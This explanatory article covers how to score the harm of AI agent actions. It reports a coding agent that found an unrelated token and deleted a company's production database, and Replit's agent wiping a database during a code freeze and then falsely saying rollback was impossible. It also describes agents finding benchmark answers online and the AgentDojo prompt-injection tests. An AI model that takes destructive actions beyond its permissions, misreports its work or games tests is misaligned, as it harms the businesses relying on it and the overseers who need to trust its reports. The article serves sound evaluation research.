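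On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in a test environment when a credential failed. It searched for another, found a Railway token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the volume that held the database. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could delete data.

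Railway restored all the deleted data from offsite disaster backups, though the deletion had looked almost irreversible. Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. Leib (2026) reported for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that both sides confirm the recovery.

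The agent deleted one volume, but the harm spread to the businesses that were PocketOS's customers. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from these businesses, which no longer had any record of them. Crane does not say how many businesses were affected. The agent could have done more damage, because the token gave access to everything in PocketOS's account.

Crane alerted Railway publicly within 10 minutes, but a single call had already done all the damage, so there was nothing left to contain. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he still did not know whether Railway could recover the data. He announced the recovery on Sunday, which puts the recovery time between 30 and about 60 hours. The restoration took about 30 minutes once he and Railway's chief executive were in contact, so most of the delay seems to have come from finding out that a good copy existed. The deletion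 also made the backups look unavailable on Railway's website, which probably made this harder.

Public records of the case differ on how bad it was. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Crane wrote his post 30 hours after the deletion, but by then his customers were working again from the old backup, with large gaps in the data. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* describes the loss but not the recovery. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry mentions that Railway helped recover the data.

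### Replit, July 2025

The Replit deletion began similarly but ended sooner. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing Replit's agent when it wiped a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

| | PocketOS | Replit |
|---|---|---|
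| What the agent deleted | A volume with the live database and its backups | A live database |
| First answer on recovery | None from Railway after 30 hours | "Impossible", from the agent |
| What restored the data | The host's offsite copies | The platform's rollback |
| Time to restoration | 30 to 60 hours | Apparently within a day |

Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He then found that the rollback worked, according to posts that LatestLY reproduced. Documentation quoted by The Stack describes a rollback that includes database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent until the rollback history expired, the loss could have become permanent. An evaluator should therefore test reversibility by attempting a restore rather than asking the agent.

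Replit has since stopped letting its agent modify production databases, and it offers seven days of history for them on one of its paid plans, according to its *Data recovery* page. The agent could still remove a table from production indirectly by removing it in development, because changes to the structure of the development database carry over when the user publishes the app.

Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the reported loss of months of work.

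### Changing one condition

Crane published no figure for his losses, so the amounts below are invented. A booking company has 200 customers and takes 300 bookings a day. Each hour of disruption costs $5 per customer, and each permanently lost booking costs $20. In the first row, an agent deletes the company's database, as happened at PocketOS. Each later row changes one condition.

| Condition | Hours disrupted | Bookings lost | Staff cost | Total loss |
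|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host restores everything from an offsite copy | 40 | 0 | $2,000 | $42,000 |
| Deletions have a 48-hour undo | 1 | 0 | $100 | $1,100 |
| Company restores its own nightly backup, stored elsewhere | 4 | up to 300 | $2,000 | up to $12,000 |
| Host has no offsite copy, and the newest backup is three months old | 40 | 27,000 | $2,000 | $582,000 |
| Token can only change domains | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

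The agent makes the same mistake every time, but the loss ranges from nothing to more than half a million dollars. An evaluator who scored the deletion on Saturday, before the recovery, would have used the fourth row. By Monday, the first row was the correct one, and its loss is about one-fourteenth as large.

Where a company stores a backup can matter more than how often it makes one. Railway offered daily backups, kept for six days, but any stored inside the deleted volume would have been deleted too. Railway has since added the 48-hour undo to its API and now delays the deletion of backups.

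Whether a narrower token would have helped depends on which limits it had. Crane complained that Railway's tokens had none. Abdelwahab says that users could limit a token to a workspace, a project or an environment, but that the website did not make the choice obvious. Those limits control where a token works, so a token for managing domains on the live system could presumably still have deleted the live volume unless Railway also limited what the token could do.

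### Add, multiply or keep apart?

The table's totals come from a simple formula:

loss = U + c × N × T + v × M + H

U is the cost of undoing the agent's action, N is the number of customers affected, T is the hours of disruption, and c is the cost per customer per hour. M is the number of unrecoverable records, and v is the cost of losing each one. H covers harm that a rollback cannot undo, such as a leak, and is zero in the table.

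Customers and hours are multiplied because each hour of disruption affects every customer involved. Permanent losses are added because they remain however quickly service returns. Multiplying all three dimensions would wrongly give zero damage for the retailer's leak of 4,000 customers' details, which caused no downtime, although the retailer spent $30,000. Adding scores for the three would also be wrong, because an agent that permanently deletes an empty temporary file would get the maximum score for irreversibility. A sum can also count the same harm twice, since a wider failure usually takes longer to repair.

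The insurance-pricing model in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) multiplies an irreversibility score by a weighted sum that includes blast radius. Irreversibility turned out to be the model's most influential dimension. Because of the multiplication, harmless deletions can score low, but the model also treats actions that only read data as unable to lead to a claim, even when an agent shows a patient's record to the wrong person. Recovery time is not among the model's five dimensions, so a one-hour outage and a 40-hour one can get the same action score.

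Evaluators should log the three dimensions separately and combine them only when they can put a cost on each. Even then, the hourly cost c is an average, since an hour without bookings costs a car-rental desk far more on a Saturday morning than at midnight. Crane's customers could also rebuild some of their lost bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, which lowers v. Logging the quantities separately lets another evaluator replace c or v and recalculate the loss.

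## How do sandboxed tests score the harm in an agent's actions?

Accidents like the one at PocketOS provide real figures for severity, but sandboxed tests let researchers study harmful actions without waiting for an accident. A sandboxed test puts an agent in an isolated, simulated workplace with invented customers, files and emails, where it can do damage without hurting anyone. The tester gets a full log of the agent's actions and can repeat the task as often as the budget allows.

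Many sandboxed tests still record harm only as a yes or a no. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) describes two episodes that a typical security benchmark would count as successful attacks. In one, the agent saves an attacker's note to a file that only the agent can read. In the other, it shares a sensitive document with an outsider, who keeps access to it. The more recent *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts harm into ten categories, such as economic harm and data loss, but scores each run only 1 or 0. Its method produced harm in 7.6% of 250 scenarios with Claude Opus 4.8 and in 31.6% with GLM-5.2. Those rates don't show whether GLM-5.2's harms were also more severe.

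ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to grade the risk of an agent's actions. According to Owiredu-Ashley, a language model simulates the agent's tools and their replies, and a model-based evaluator then estimates how risky the agent's behavior was. ToolEmu tests for mistakes agents make when a user's instructions are incomplete, rather than for attacks. One drawback is that the severity is partly fictional, because the simulating model may have to make up facts such as whether a deleted file has a backup. Jung and colleagues also used a language model to simulate their 30 services.

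### Princeton's safety score

Rabanser and colleagues, a Princeton team whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, score safety from the frequency and severity of rule violations:

safety = 1 − probability of a violation × mean severity of a violation

A violation might be refunding more than the customer paid, or opening an account without checking who is asking. Low-, medium- and high-severity violations have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and only the worst violation in a run counts. Scores range from 0 for an agent that commits a high-severity violation in every run to 1 for an agent that never breaks a rule.

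Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The detailed safety results come from τ-bench, in which the agent handles customer service for an airline, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a simulated database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26 and ran each one five times. Dropping the faulty tasks improved almost every agent's safety score, so errors in a test can make agents look more dangerous than they are.

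OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is older than nearly all the models in the study, read the logs and scored each violation from 0 to 10. The researchers then grouped the scores into three grades. A score of 6 to 8 is "high" in the judge's instructions, which list exposed personal data as an example, but medium in the formula. Only scores above 8, which the instructions associate with destructive operations and data loss, get the full weight. A leak of personal data that scores 7 therefore counts half as much as a data loss that scores 9, regardless of how many customers each affects.

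Recent models break the rules much less often. The figures below come from the *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* pages of the Princeton team's public dashboard.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation | 64.1% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Mean severity of a violation | 0.70 | 0.625 | 0.60 |
| Safety score | 0.551 | 0.968 | 0.962 |

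GPT-5.5 breaks rules about a tenth as often as Claude 3 Haiku, but its violations are only slightly milder. It is also no safer than GPT-5.2 on this score, although it completes 79.5% of the tasks, compared with 60.3% for GPT-5.2. The percentages are more consistent with 78 runs per model (three per task) than with 130 (five per task). If there were 78 runs, GPT-5.5 violated a rule in five and GPT-5.2 in four, far too few to compare their mean severities.

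In Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a ranking of 13 agents, the share of runs with a violation ranges from 1% to 33%, while mean severity ranges only from 0.50 to 0.75. This is partly because the severity weights run from 0.25 to 1, so one agent's mean severity can be at most four times another's. Differences in the safety score therefore mostly reflect frequency. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but a mean above 0.5 is possible only if some violations got the top weight.

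Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. Each has an exact dollar amount, so a tester could add up the overpayments in the simulated database instead of grading them.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability average so that averaging doesn't hide rare catastrophes, and they treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint. But the safety score is itself an average. Their example of a hidden danger, an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm 1% of the time, would score 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, which is higher than GPT-5.5's score.

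### A safer score and a larger loss

The weights that made generation B look safer than generation A can also mislead when two agents break rules equally often. In this invented example, agents X and Y each violate a rule on 10% of tasks. X's violations are all medium, so its score is:

1 − 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95

Of Y's violations, 90% are low and 10% are high. Their mean severity is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.325, which gives:

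1 − 0.10 × 0.325 = 0.9675

Y therefore looks safer, but its expected loss could be about a hundred times X's. If a low violation costs $10, a medium one $100 and a high one $100,000, X's expected loss is $10 per task. Y's average violation costs $10,009, so its expected loss is about $1,001 per task.

The two agents have equal expected losses when a high violation costs $910, about nine times as much as a medium one, and Y is the worse agent at any higher cost. The weights count a high violation as twice as bad as a medium one. Y's score would be 0.9675 whether its high violations cost $910 or $10 million each.

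### Grading the worst action

Owiredu-Ashley grades what the agent did to its environment on a seven-level scale. The grade depends on whether an action was reversible, whether it reached anyone besides the user, and whether it gave someone new access. The first two criteria resemble the reversibility and blast radius that a company can record after a real accident.

He applied the scale to AgentDojo, a security benchmark that gives the agent a simulated mailbox, calendar and cloud drive. The benchmark plants an attacker's instruction in something the agent reads and tests whether the agent obeys it.

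A program grades each action by fixed rules. It looks up the action in a table of the agent's 24 tools, 14 of which only read data and so always get the lowest grade. For the other ten, the table records whether the effect is reversible and whether it grants access. Whether the effect reaches anyone else can depend on the action's details, such as an email's recipient. The program counts an action as harmful only if it serves the attacker's goal, for instance by involving the attacker's address, so the agent isn't penalized for emails that the user requested. It checks first whether the action grants new access, then whether it affects anyone else, then whether it can be reversed. The whole episode gets the grade of its worst action.

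These rules always produce the same grade for the same log, but they don't account for the data's value. If an attacker gets the agent to share a lunch menu, the episode is graded L5, while deleting the only copy of a year's accounts is graded L3. The program also requires an attacker with an identifiable target, so in its present form it could not grade the PocketOS deletion, which involved no attacker.

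The study covers 410 episodes and cost less than $15 to run. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at L0 in every episode, so GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, caused all the harm. The table shows its results with and without spotlighting, a defense that marks text from outside sources so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions.

| Level | Worst outcome | Episodes without spotlighting | Episodes with spotlighting |
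|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | No harmful effect | 15 | 19 |
| L1 | A control blocked a harmful attempt | 0 | 0 |
| L2 | Reversible, affected only the user | 0 | 0 |
| L3 | Irreversible, affected only the user | 4 | 4 |
| L4 | Reached another person, an outside address or shared data | 30 | 24 |
| L5 | Gave someone new access or powers | 0 | 1 |
| L6 | A chain of harmful actions of increasing severity | 1 | 2 |

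By the benchmark's count, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 48% to 40% with spotlighting, but the number of episodes at L5 or L6 rose from one to three. Owiredu-Ashley concludes that the attacks that still succeeded had become more dangerous.

Three episodes are too few to support that conclusion. If spotlighting made no difference and the four L5 and L6 episodes were split at random between the two groups of 50, at least three would land in the spotlighting group about 31% of the time. The drop in successful attacks, from 24 to 20, could easily be due to chance too. Owiredu-Ashley acknowledges that his estimates for the top levels rest on few episodes.

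Even if the counts were exact, they would not show that spotlighting increased total harm. The spotlighting group has six fewer episodes at L4 and two more at L5 or L6, so it did more harm overall only if an episode at L5 or L6 does more than three times as much harm as one at L4. The levels are ordinal, so they rank episodes by severity but don't measure how much worse one level is than another.

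The evidence that pass-or-fail scoring misses harm is stronger. Without spotlighting, the benchmark counted 24 successful attacks, but the program found 35 episodes in which the agent completed a harmful action. In a test of another defense, the benchmark counted no successful attacks in 55 episodes, while the program found one at L4.

### How well language models judge severity

A rule-based program works only after someone has listed the effects of every tool, so many tests have a language model read the log instead. Owiredu-Ashley compared the two approaches. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash graded 188 episodes, half of them harmful, from plain accounts of the agent's steps. They matched the program's level exactly in 90%, 86% and 97% of episodes respectively. Agreement among the three models was 0.91 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level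 expected by chance.

The quadratic weighted kappa between Owiredu-Ashley's model judges and the program ranged from 0.88 to 0.97. MIT's two human reviewers reached only 0.31 when they graded real incidents, but their task was very different. They had to decide how much harm an event had done to society, while Owiredu-Ashley's judges had to work out whether an email had gone to an outsider. Agreement with the program also shows only that the models can apply its rules, not that the severity levels match the size of the losses.

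All three judges did worst on the most severe episodes. They graded every L6 episode as L4, because they identified the worst single step but did not account for a later step that escalated it. Only three of the 188 episodes were L6, so Gemini 3.5 Flash could miss them all and still match the program 97% of the time. High overall agreement is therefore weak evidence that a judge can grade the most severe episodes.

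*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found a similar weakness when it compared model judges with three human annotators on 200 runs by coding agents. The judges agreed strongly with the annotators on narrow checks, such as which files an agent had read. They had difficulty determining whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log.

Judges can also be too strict or too lenient. Owiredu-Ashley's judges tended to grade slightly too high, mainly because they mistook harmless messages to outsiders for attacks. But in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 recorded far fewer safety events than human raters, and one of the largest gaps was on irreversible actions. Testers therefore can't correct judge error by shifting every score by a fixed amount.

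Some comparisons favor model judges. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, two model judges agreed with a rule-based grader on at least 95% of its flags, although those flags record whether a failure happened, not how bad it was. *Chain of Risk* (2026) tested severity scores on a scale from 1 to 5. Judges' scores for final responses had a correlation of 0.82 with people's scores, compared with 0.78 between one person and another. But *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that different judges gave contrasting verdicts on the same input and were generally poor at spotting unsafe financial advice. The last two studies graded text rather than actions, so neither shows how well a judge can score the harm from an action such as deleting a database.

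Judge error matters more as agents improve. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of clean runs, a flawless agent would appear to commit about four violations in 78 runs, as many as GPT-5.2 seems to have committed. Rabanser and colleagues list their reliance on a model judge as a limitation and leave human validation to future work.

### Small stakes and recognizable tests

A sandboxed test can only reveal losses that its tools allow. An agent in τ-bench can issue the wrong refund or cancel the wrong flight, but it can't find a stray credential and delete the airline's whole database, which is roughly what happened to PocketOS. In Owiredu-Ashley's tests, only one of the 24 tools lets an agent reach L5. A low severity score may therefore mean only that the agent's tools couldn't cause a large loss. The number of runs is another limit, since even 130 runs without a severe violation could not rule out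 a 2.3% rate of such violations.

Sandboxes also tend to have fewer complications than real workplaces. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* added four everyday hazards to simulated tasks, including a message from an acquaintance who wants to change the user's request and an error that doesn't reveal whether an action took effect. With all four present, the average pass rate across 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. Claude Fable 5.1's pass rate fell from 96.6% to 56.0%. The researchers planted these hazards deliberately, so the lower figures are not estimates of real failure rates, and pass rates don't measure the size of losses. But the drop suggests that failure rates in a sandbox without such hazards poorly predict failure rates at work.

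Agents may also notice that they are in a test. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that the paths of attached files in GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant questions, contained the benchmark's name. In many cases the agent went straight to a website that hosted the answers. The team has since removed the name and blocked common sites that host the benchmark.

This was cheating on accuracy, and it doesn't show that any agent changed how safely it behaved. Still, an agent that recognizes a test could be more careful than usual because it expects a grade, or less careful because it believes nothing is real. The first effect would make the agent look safer than it usually is, and the second would make it look less safe. The score alone would not reveal either one.

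### Counts instead of weights

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of metrics is subjective, and they cite no loss data for the weights. Better weights would be hard to find because the cost of a violation depends on who suffers it. For example, a leaked record could cost a hospital far more than a furniture shop.

A tester can avoid choosing weights by publishing the total number of runs and the number at each grade, as Owiredu-Ashley does. Each company can then weight the grades by its own costs.

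The company would still have to estimate the average cost of a violation in the top grade. For agent Y, that figure accounts for almost all of the expected loss. The top grade has no upper limit, so its average could depend on a few losses much larger than any the company has seen.

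## What is a heavy-tailed loss distribution, and would agent losses follow one?

How much a few huge losses matter depends on the tail of the loss distribution, which is the part above a high threshold. Human height has a very thin tail. If the world's tallest person joined 1,000 others in a hall, the average height would rise by less than a millimeter. Financial losses can have a much heavier tail. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) examined 2,476 malicious cyber incidents with a known cost. The median loss was $150,000, but the mean was $17.8 million, about 120 times as much.

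A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than an exponential distribution's. Under an exponential distribution, if one loss in 10 exceeds $10,000, only one in 10 billion exceeds $100,000. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, one in 100 might exceed $100,000.

### The Pareto law

The simplest heavy-tailed model is the Pareto distribution, which gives the probability that a loss X exceeds an amount x:

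P(X > x) = (x_m / x)^α, for x ≥ x_m

Here x_m is the smallest loss that the law covers, and α is the tail index. Each tenfold increase in the loss divides its probability by 10^α, so a lower α means more extreme losses. The mean is the area under this curve, counting the stretch from 0 to x_m, where the probability is 1:

mean = x_m + ∫ (x_m / x)^α dx = αx_m / (α − 1)

The integral runs from x_m to infinity and is finite only if α is above 1. The variance, which measures how widely losses spread around the mean, is finite only if α is above 2. The table shows the effect on losses that start at $1,000.

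| α | Median loss | Mean loss | Losses above $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1,260 | $1,500 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 2 | $1,410 | $2,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1.33 | $1,680 | $4,030 | 1 in 9,800 |
| 1.1 | $1,880 | $11,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 | $2,000 | Infinite | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.7 | $2,690 | Infinite | 1 in 126 |

Between α = 1.1 and α = 1, the median rises by only about $120, but the mean goes from $11,000 to infinity.

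A simple lottery can have an infinite mean. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, discuss the St. Petersburg lottery, which pays $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Its mean is infinite because every possible prize adds $1 to it and there is no largest prize. A Pareto distribution with α = 1 also has an infinite mean, because losses between $10,000 and $100,000 add as much to it as losses between $100,000 and $1 million, and so on for each tenfold range. Each loss is still finite, and so is the average of any sample, but that average tends to grow with the sample size.

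### Two alternatives that look the same

A loss follows a lognormal distribution if its logarithm follows a normal distribution. This can happen when a loss is the product of many independent factors, such as the number of records affected, the cost of each record and the days until somebody notices. The lognormal is heavy-tailed too, but its tail eventually becomes thinner than any Pareto tail, and its mean is always finite.

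The generalized Pareto distribution describes only the losses above a chosen threshold u. The probability that such a loss exceeds the threshold by more than y is:

P(X − u > y | X > u) = (1 + ξy / β)^(−1/ξ)

β sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail index is 1/ξ, so the mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and if ξ is negative, losses have a maximum. Analysts like this distribution because of a theorem that Chen and Wang cite. If losses above an ever higher threshold settle into any stable shape, it must be this one. An analyst can therefore fit the tail without knowing the shape of the rest, a method known as peaks over threshold.

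Small samples rarely show which distribution is right, because the candidates differ mainly at losses too rare to appear. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator has 100 losses above $10,000 and is choosing between a Pareto law with α = 1 and a lognormal with a median of about $590 and a standard deviation of 2.2 on the natural-log scale.

| Losses above | Expected number, Pareto | Expected number, lognormal |
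|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 33 | 38 |
| $100,000 | 10 | 10 |
| $1 million | 1 | 0.4 |
| $10 million | 0.1 | 0.005 |

Chance alone typically moves the number of losses above $30,000 by about five in either direction, so 100 losses aren't enough to tell a lognormal distribution from a Pareto. But the mean of the losses above $10,000 is about $55,000 under the lognormal and infinite under the Pareto.

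Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with real data in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*. They used a language model to find more than 150 cyber events with at least two victims each in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They measured an event's size by its number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year. To test a power law (a Pareto-type tail), they fitted one, simulated new data from it, and checked how often the simulated data fitted worse than the real data. This happened 52% of the time, so a power law was plausible, since only a share below 10% would have counted against it. A lognormal and a power law with an exponential cutoff both fitted slightly better, but the differences were far from statistically significant.

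### Tail indices from other fields

Banks record operational losses, which come from fraud, errors and failed systems. Chen and Wang cite a 2004 analysis of these losses that found tail indices between 0.7 and 1.2 for eight lines of banking business. The data came from the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, and the analyst pooled different banks' losses within each business line and used the peaks-over-threshold method. Six of the eight indices were below 1, but only two were significantly below it. *A multivariate piecing-together approach with an application to operational loss data* (2012) also has estimates on both sides of 1, equivalent to tail indices of about 1.22 and 0.98. Embrechts, Furrer and Kaufmann warn in *Quantifying Regulatory Capital for Operational Risk* that such data barely meet the assumptions of these methods.

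For cyber losses, Chen and Wang give a range of 0.6 to 0.7. One of their sources is *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (2019), in which Eling and Wirfs picked cyber incidents out of a database of operational losses and fitted the tail by peaks over threshold. Eling, Ibragimov and Ning used other methods, including Hill's estimator, and found an infinite mean in most of their cyber data. Hill's estimator divides each of the largest losses by the threshold, averages the natural logarithms of those ratios, and takes the inverse of that average. For example, if four losses of $12,000, $15,000, $30,000 and $400,000 exceed a threshold of $10,000 (real studies use many more losses), the estimate is 0.74, which implies an infinite mean. If the largest had been $60,000, the estimate would be 1.15 and the mean finite.

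But those data have large gaps. In one of their databases, only 357 of the 17,845 negligent incidents (2%) had a known financial loss. Another holds only publicly reported losses above $100,000. Eling and colleagues used the introduction of US breach-notification laws to test for selection bias and found no strong evidence of serious bias, but that test can't recover the missing amounts.

The figure for decentralized finance, in which programs on a blockchain hold and lend money, is higher but less well supported. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) examined 601 technical exploits that cost $9.60 billion in total and reported a power-law exponent of about 1.33. They do not state how they estimated it or whether it is a tail index. Some authors instead report the exponent of the probability density, which is the tail index plus 1. Henderson and colleagues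 do this, so their exponent of 1.74 means a tail index of 0.74.

If 1.33 were also a density exponent, the tail index would be 0.33, and one or two thefts would normally account for 80% of the losses. Elem and Talmon report that "fewer than 50" thefts account for that share, which fits a higher index better. But if losses followed a Pareto law with a tail index of 1.33 over the whole range, the 50 largest thefts would account for only a little over half of the total. Elem and Talmon also cite a goodness-of-fit p-value below 0.001 as confirmation of a power law, although a value that low normally counts against the fitted distribution.

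The result also depends on which losses they counted. They left out ten "systemic failures", such as the collapse of the cryptocurrency Terra, because no emergency pause could have prevented them. Those ten cost $61.8 billion, more than six times as much as all 601 exploits combined.

None of these indices is an estimate for agents. Thieves look for the most valuable target they can reach, whereas an agent that deletes the wrong database does so by accident. Banks' recorded losses reflect approval rules they have built around their staff over decades. Henderson and colleagues counted victims rather than dollars. Accidents can still be more severe than attacks. In the database of losses above $100,000, negligent cyber incidents cost $57.2 million on average, compared with $27.2 million for malicious ones.

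### Borrowing a tail

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes borrowing distributions from similar systems because so few data exist on the measurable effects of AI. For a warehouse robot, for example, an analyst could start with the failure record of older machines and add a small probability ε of an extreme failure from a generalized Pareto distribution:

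F(t) = (1 − ε) × F_ordinary(t) + ε × F_extreme(t)

Each F gives the probability that the loss or delay is at most t. Experts choose ε and the shape of the extreme part, and revise them as they observe failures.

Generation B, the invented agent that fails rarely but sometimes very expensively, is a mixture of this kind, with ε at 1 in 500. Each of its costly failures lost $200,000. Suppose those losses instead follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $100,000. If α is 2, their mean is still $200,000 and the expected loss stays at about $2.25 per task. If α is 1.1, their mean is $1.1 million and the expected loss rises to about $11.25 per task. If α is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite. An estimate of B's expected loss can therefore depend more on an expert's guess at α than on everything a tester has measured about B's ordinary failures.

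### Why agents could have a heavy tail

The most direct reason to expect a heavy tail is that agents have access to assets of very unequal value. A deleted database might take a hobbyist an evening to fix but cost a bank many millions of dollars. Chen and Wang list firm sizes among the quantities with a tail index of about 1. If a mistake destroys some fraction of a firm's assets that doesn't depend on the firm's size, the losses have the same tail index as the assets. Large firms probably give an agent access to a smaller share of their assets, which would thin the tail. Unequal asset values also matter more to a developer whose agents serve thousands of companies than to one small shop, whose assets cap its losses.

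Damage that compounds before anyone detects it can produce a Pareto tail even when all assets are alike. Suppose that an agent enters a wrong price in a product table, and other agents copy it into quotes and orders that feed further decisions. The loss starts at L₀ and grows at a constant rate g, so that after time T it is L₀e^(gT). If staff have the same chance of noticing in every hour, with an average of d detections per hour, the probability of still not having noticed after time T is e^(−dT). Combining the two gives:

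P(loss > x) = (L₀ / x)^(d/g)

This is a Pareto law with α = d/g. If the damage doubles every hour, g is about 0.69. When detection takes one hour on average, α is 1.44 and the mean loss is about 3.3 times L₀. When it averages two hours, α is 0.72 and the mean is infinite.

The result depends on the damage compounding. Elem and Talmon model the loss from an exploit as a constant damage rate multiplied by the time to containment. With the same detection times, their model gives only an exponential tail. A constant rate could still produce a heavy tail if detection times vary enormously, and for cyber incidents they may. In one of Eling and colleagues' databases, the delay before first notice had a mean of 182 days and a median of 33, whereas exponential delays with the same mean would have a median of 126. The PocketOS deletion, by contrast, was over in nine seconds and left no ongoing damage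 to compound.

A third mechanism is a defect shared by many copies of an agent, like the hypothetical $30,000 leak that added up to $15 million across 500 retailers. Henderson and colleagues give an example from ordinary software, CrowdStrike's faulty update, where one product connected many victims. If the number of affected copies varies enormously between defects, the total loss per defect can have a heavy tail even when losses from single failures do not. Insurers use the term "accumulation risk" for the risk that one cause hits many policyholders at once.

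### Can the mean really be infinite?

No agent can lose more money than exists. Chen and Wang, who recommend taking infinite-mean models seriously, accept this point. Most agents have much lower limits. An agent allowed to refund up to $500 per order can't lose $1 million on a single refund, though it could make 1,000 wrong refunds and lose $500,000. People also act to limit damage as it spreads. Henderson and colleagues note that during the NotPetya cyberattack, companies that had not yet been hit switched off their computers to avoid infection.

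Any such limit makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends on how high the limit is. The table below assumes a Pareto distribution with α = 0.7 and a minimum loss of $1,000, and counts any loss above the limit as equal to the limit.

| Cap on a single loss | Losses that reach the cap | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 in 5 | $4,300 |
| $1 million | 1 in 126 | $24,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 16,000 | $208,000 |

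With a $10,000 cap, an evaluator who has 100 losses will see about 20 of them at the cap, and the average is easy to estimate. If the cap is $1 billion, even 1,000 losses would probably include none that reach it, and the largest would typically be around $33 million. The true mean is still finite, but about two-thirds of it comes from the parts of losses above $33 million, where the evaluator has almost no data.

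*Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) formalizes this limit for expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss within a stated worst share of cases. With N losses from a Pareto model, an analyst cannot generally estimate expected shortfall reliably for a worst share smaller than some constant divided by N. This is a best case because it assumes the Pareto model is correct.

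Analysts who know the cap can build it into the calculation. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) describes a method for losses with a very wide but limited range, which can appear to have an infinite mean. The method uses a logarithm to transform the losses so that they have no upper limit, fits the tail of the transformed losses, and converts the result back into a finite mean. That mean still depends on the cap and on a tail fitted to few losses. Chen and Wang warn that capping an infinite-mean model can give varying or misleading results. They advise using methods based on ranked losses, such as medians and other percentiles, instead of averages when an infinite-mean model remains possible.

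Losses across all agents in use are probably heavy-tailed up to some high cap, mainly because some agents can reach far more valuable assets than others. For a single agent, its permissions are a better guide to possible losses than a tail index taken from bank data. An agent that can only issue refunds, limited to $500 each and $5,000 a day, can lose the company at most $5,000 a day. If an agent holds an administrator's password for the company's cloud account, the cap may be the value of the whole business, and a log of ordinary failures contains almost no information about losses of that size.

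## Why is the average loss so hard to estimate?

The sample mean of an agent's severity is the total loss in its record divided by the number of failures. When losses are heavy-tailed, the sample mean is usually lower than the true mean, and a single large loss can raise it sharply.

In this invented example, an agent's losses follow a Pareto law with a minimum of $1,000 and a tail index α of 1.2. The true mean is 1.2 × $1,000 / 0.2 = $6,000, but half of the failures cost less than $1,800 and 88% cost less than the mean. Losses above $1 million are rare but matter a great deal:

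chance that a failure costs more than $1 million = 1,000^(−1.2) ≈ 1 in 4,000

share of the mean that comes from those failures = 1,000^(1 − 1.2) ≈ 25%

A record of 1,000 failures has about a 78% chance of containing none of them, and records without one average about $4,500. Across all possible records, the median average is about $4,650, and roughly five in six averages are below $6,000. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, a book by the former options trader Nassim Taleb, calls the sample mean biased for this reason. In the usual statistical sense it is unbiased, because a few records with enormous averages balance the many low ones. But an evaluator who has only one record will probably underestimate the average loss.

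Suppose the average loss is $4,500 after 1,000 failures and the next failure costs $5 million. The average jumps to about $9,500, although the agent has not changed, and then gradually falls as ordinary failures accumulate. Taleb uses the example of two randomly chosen people who together own $36 million to show how a single value can dominate a total. They are far more likely to own about $35,999,000 and $1,000 than $18 million each.

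### How slowly the average settles

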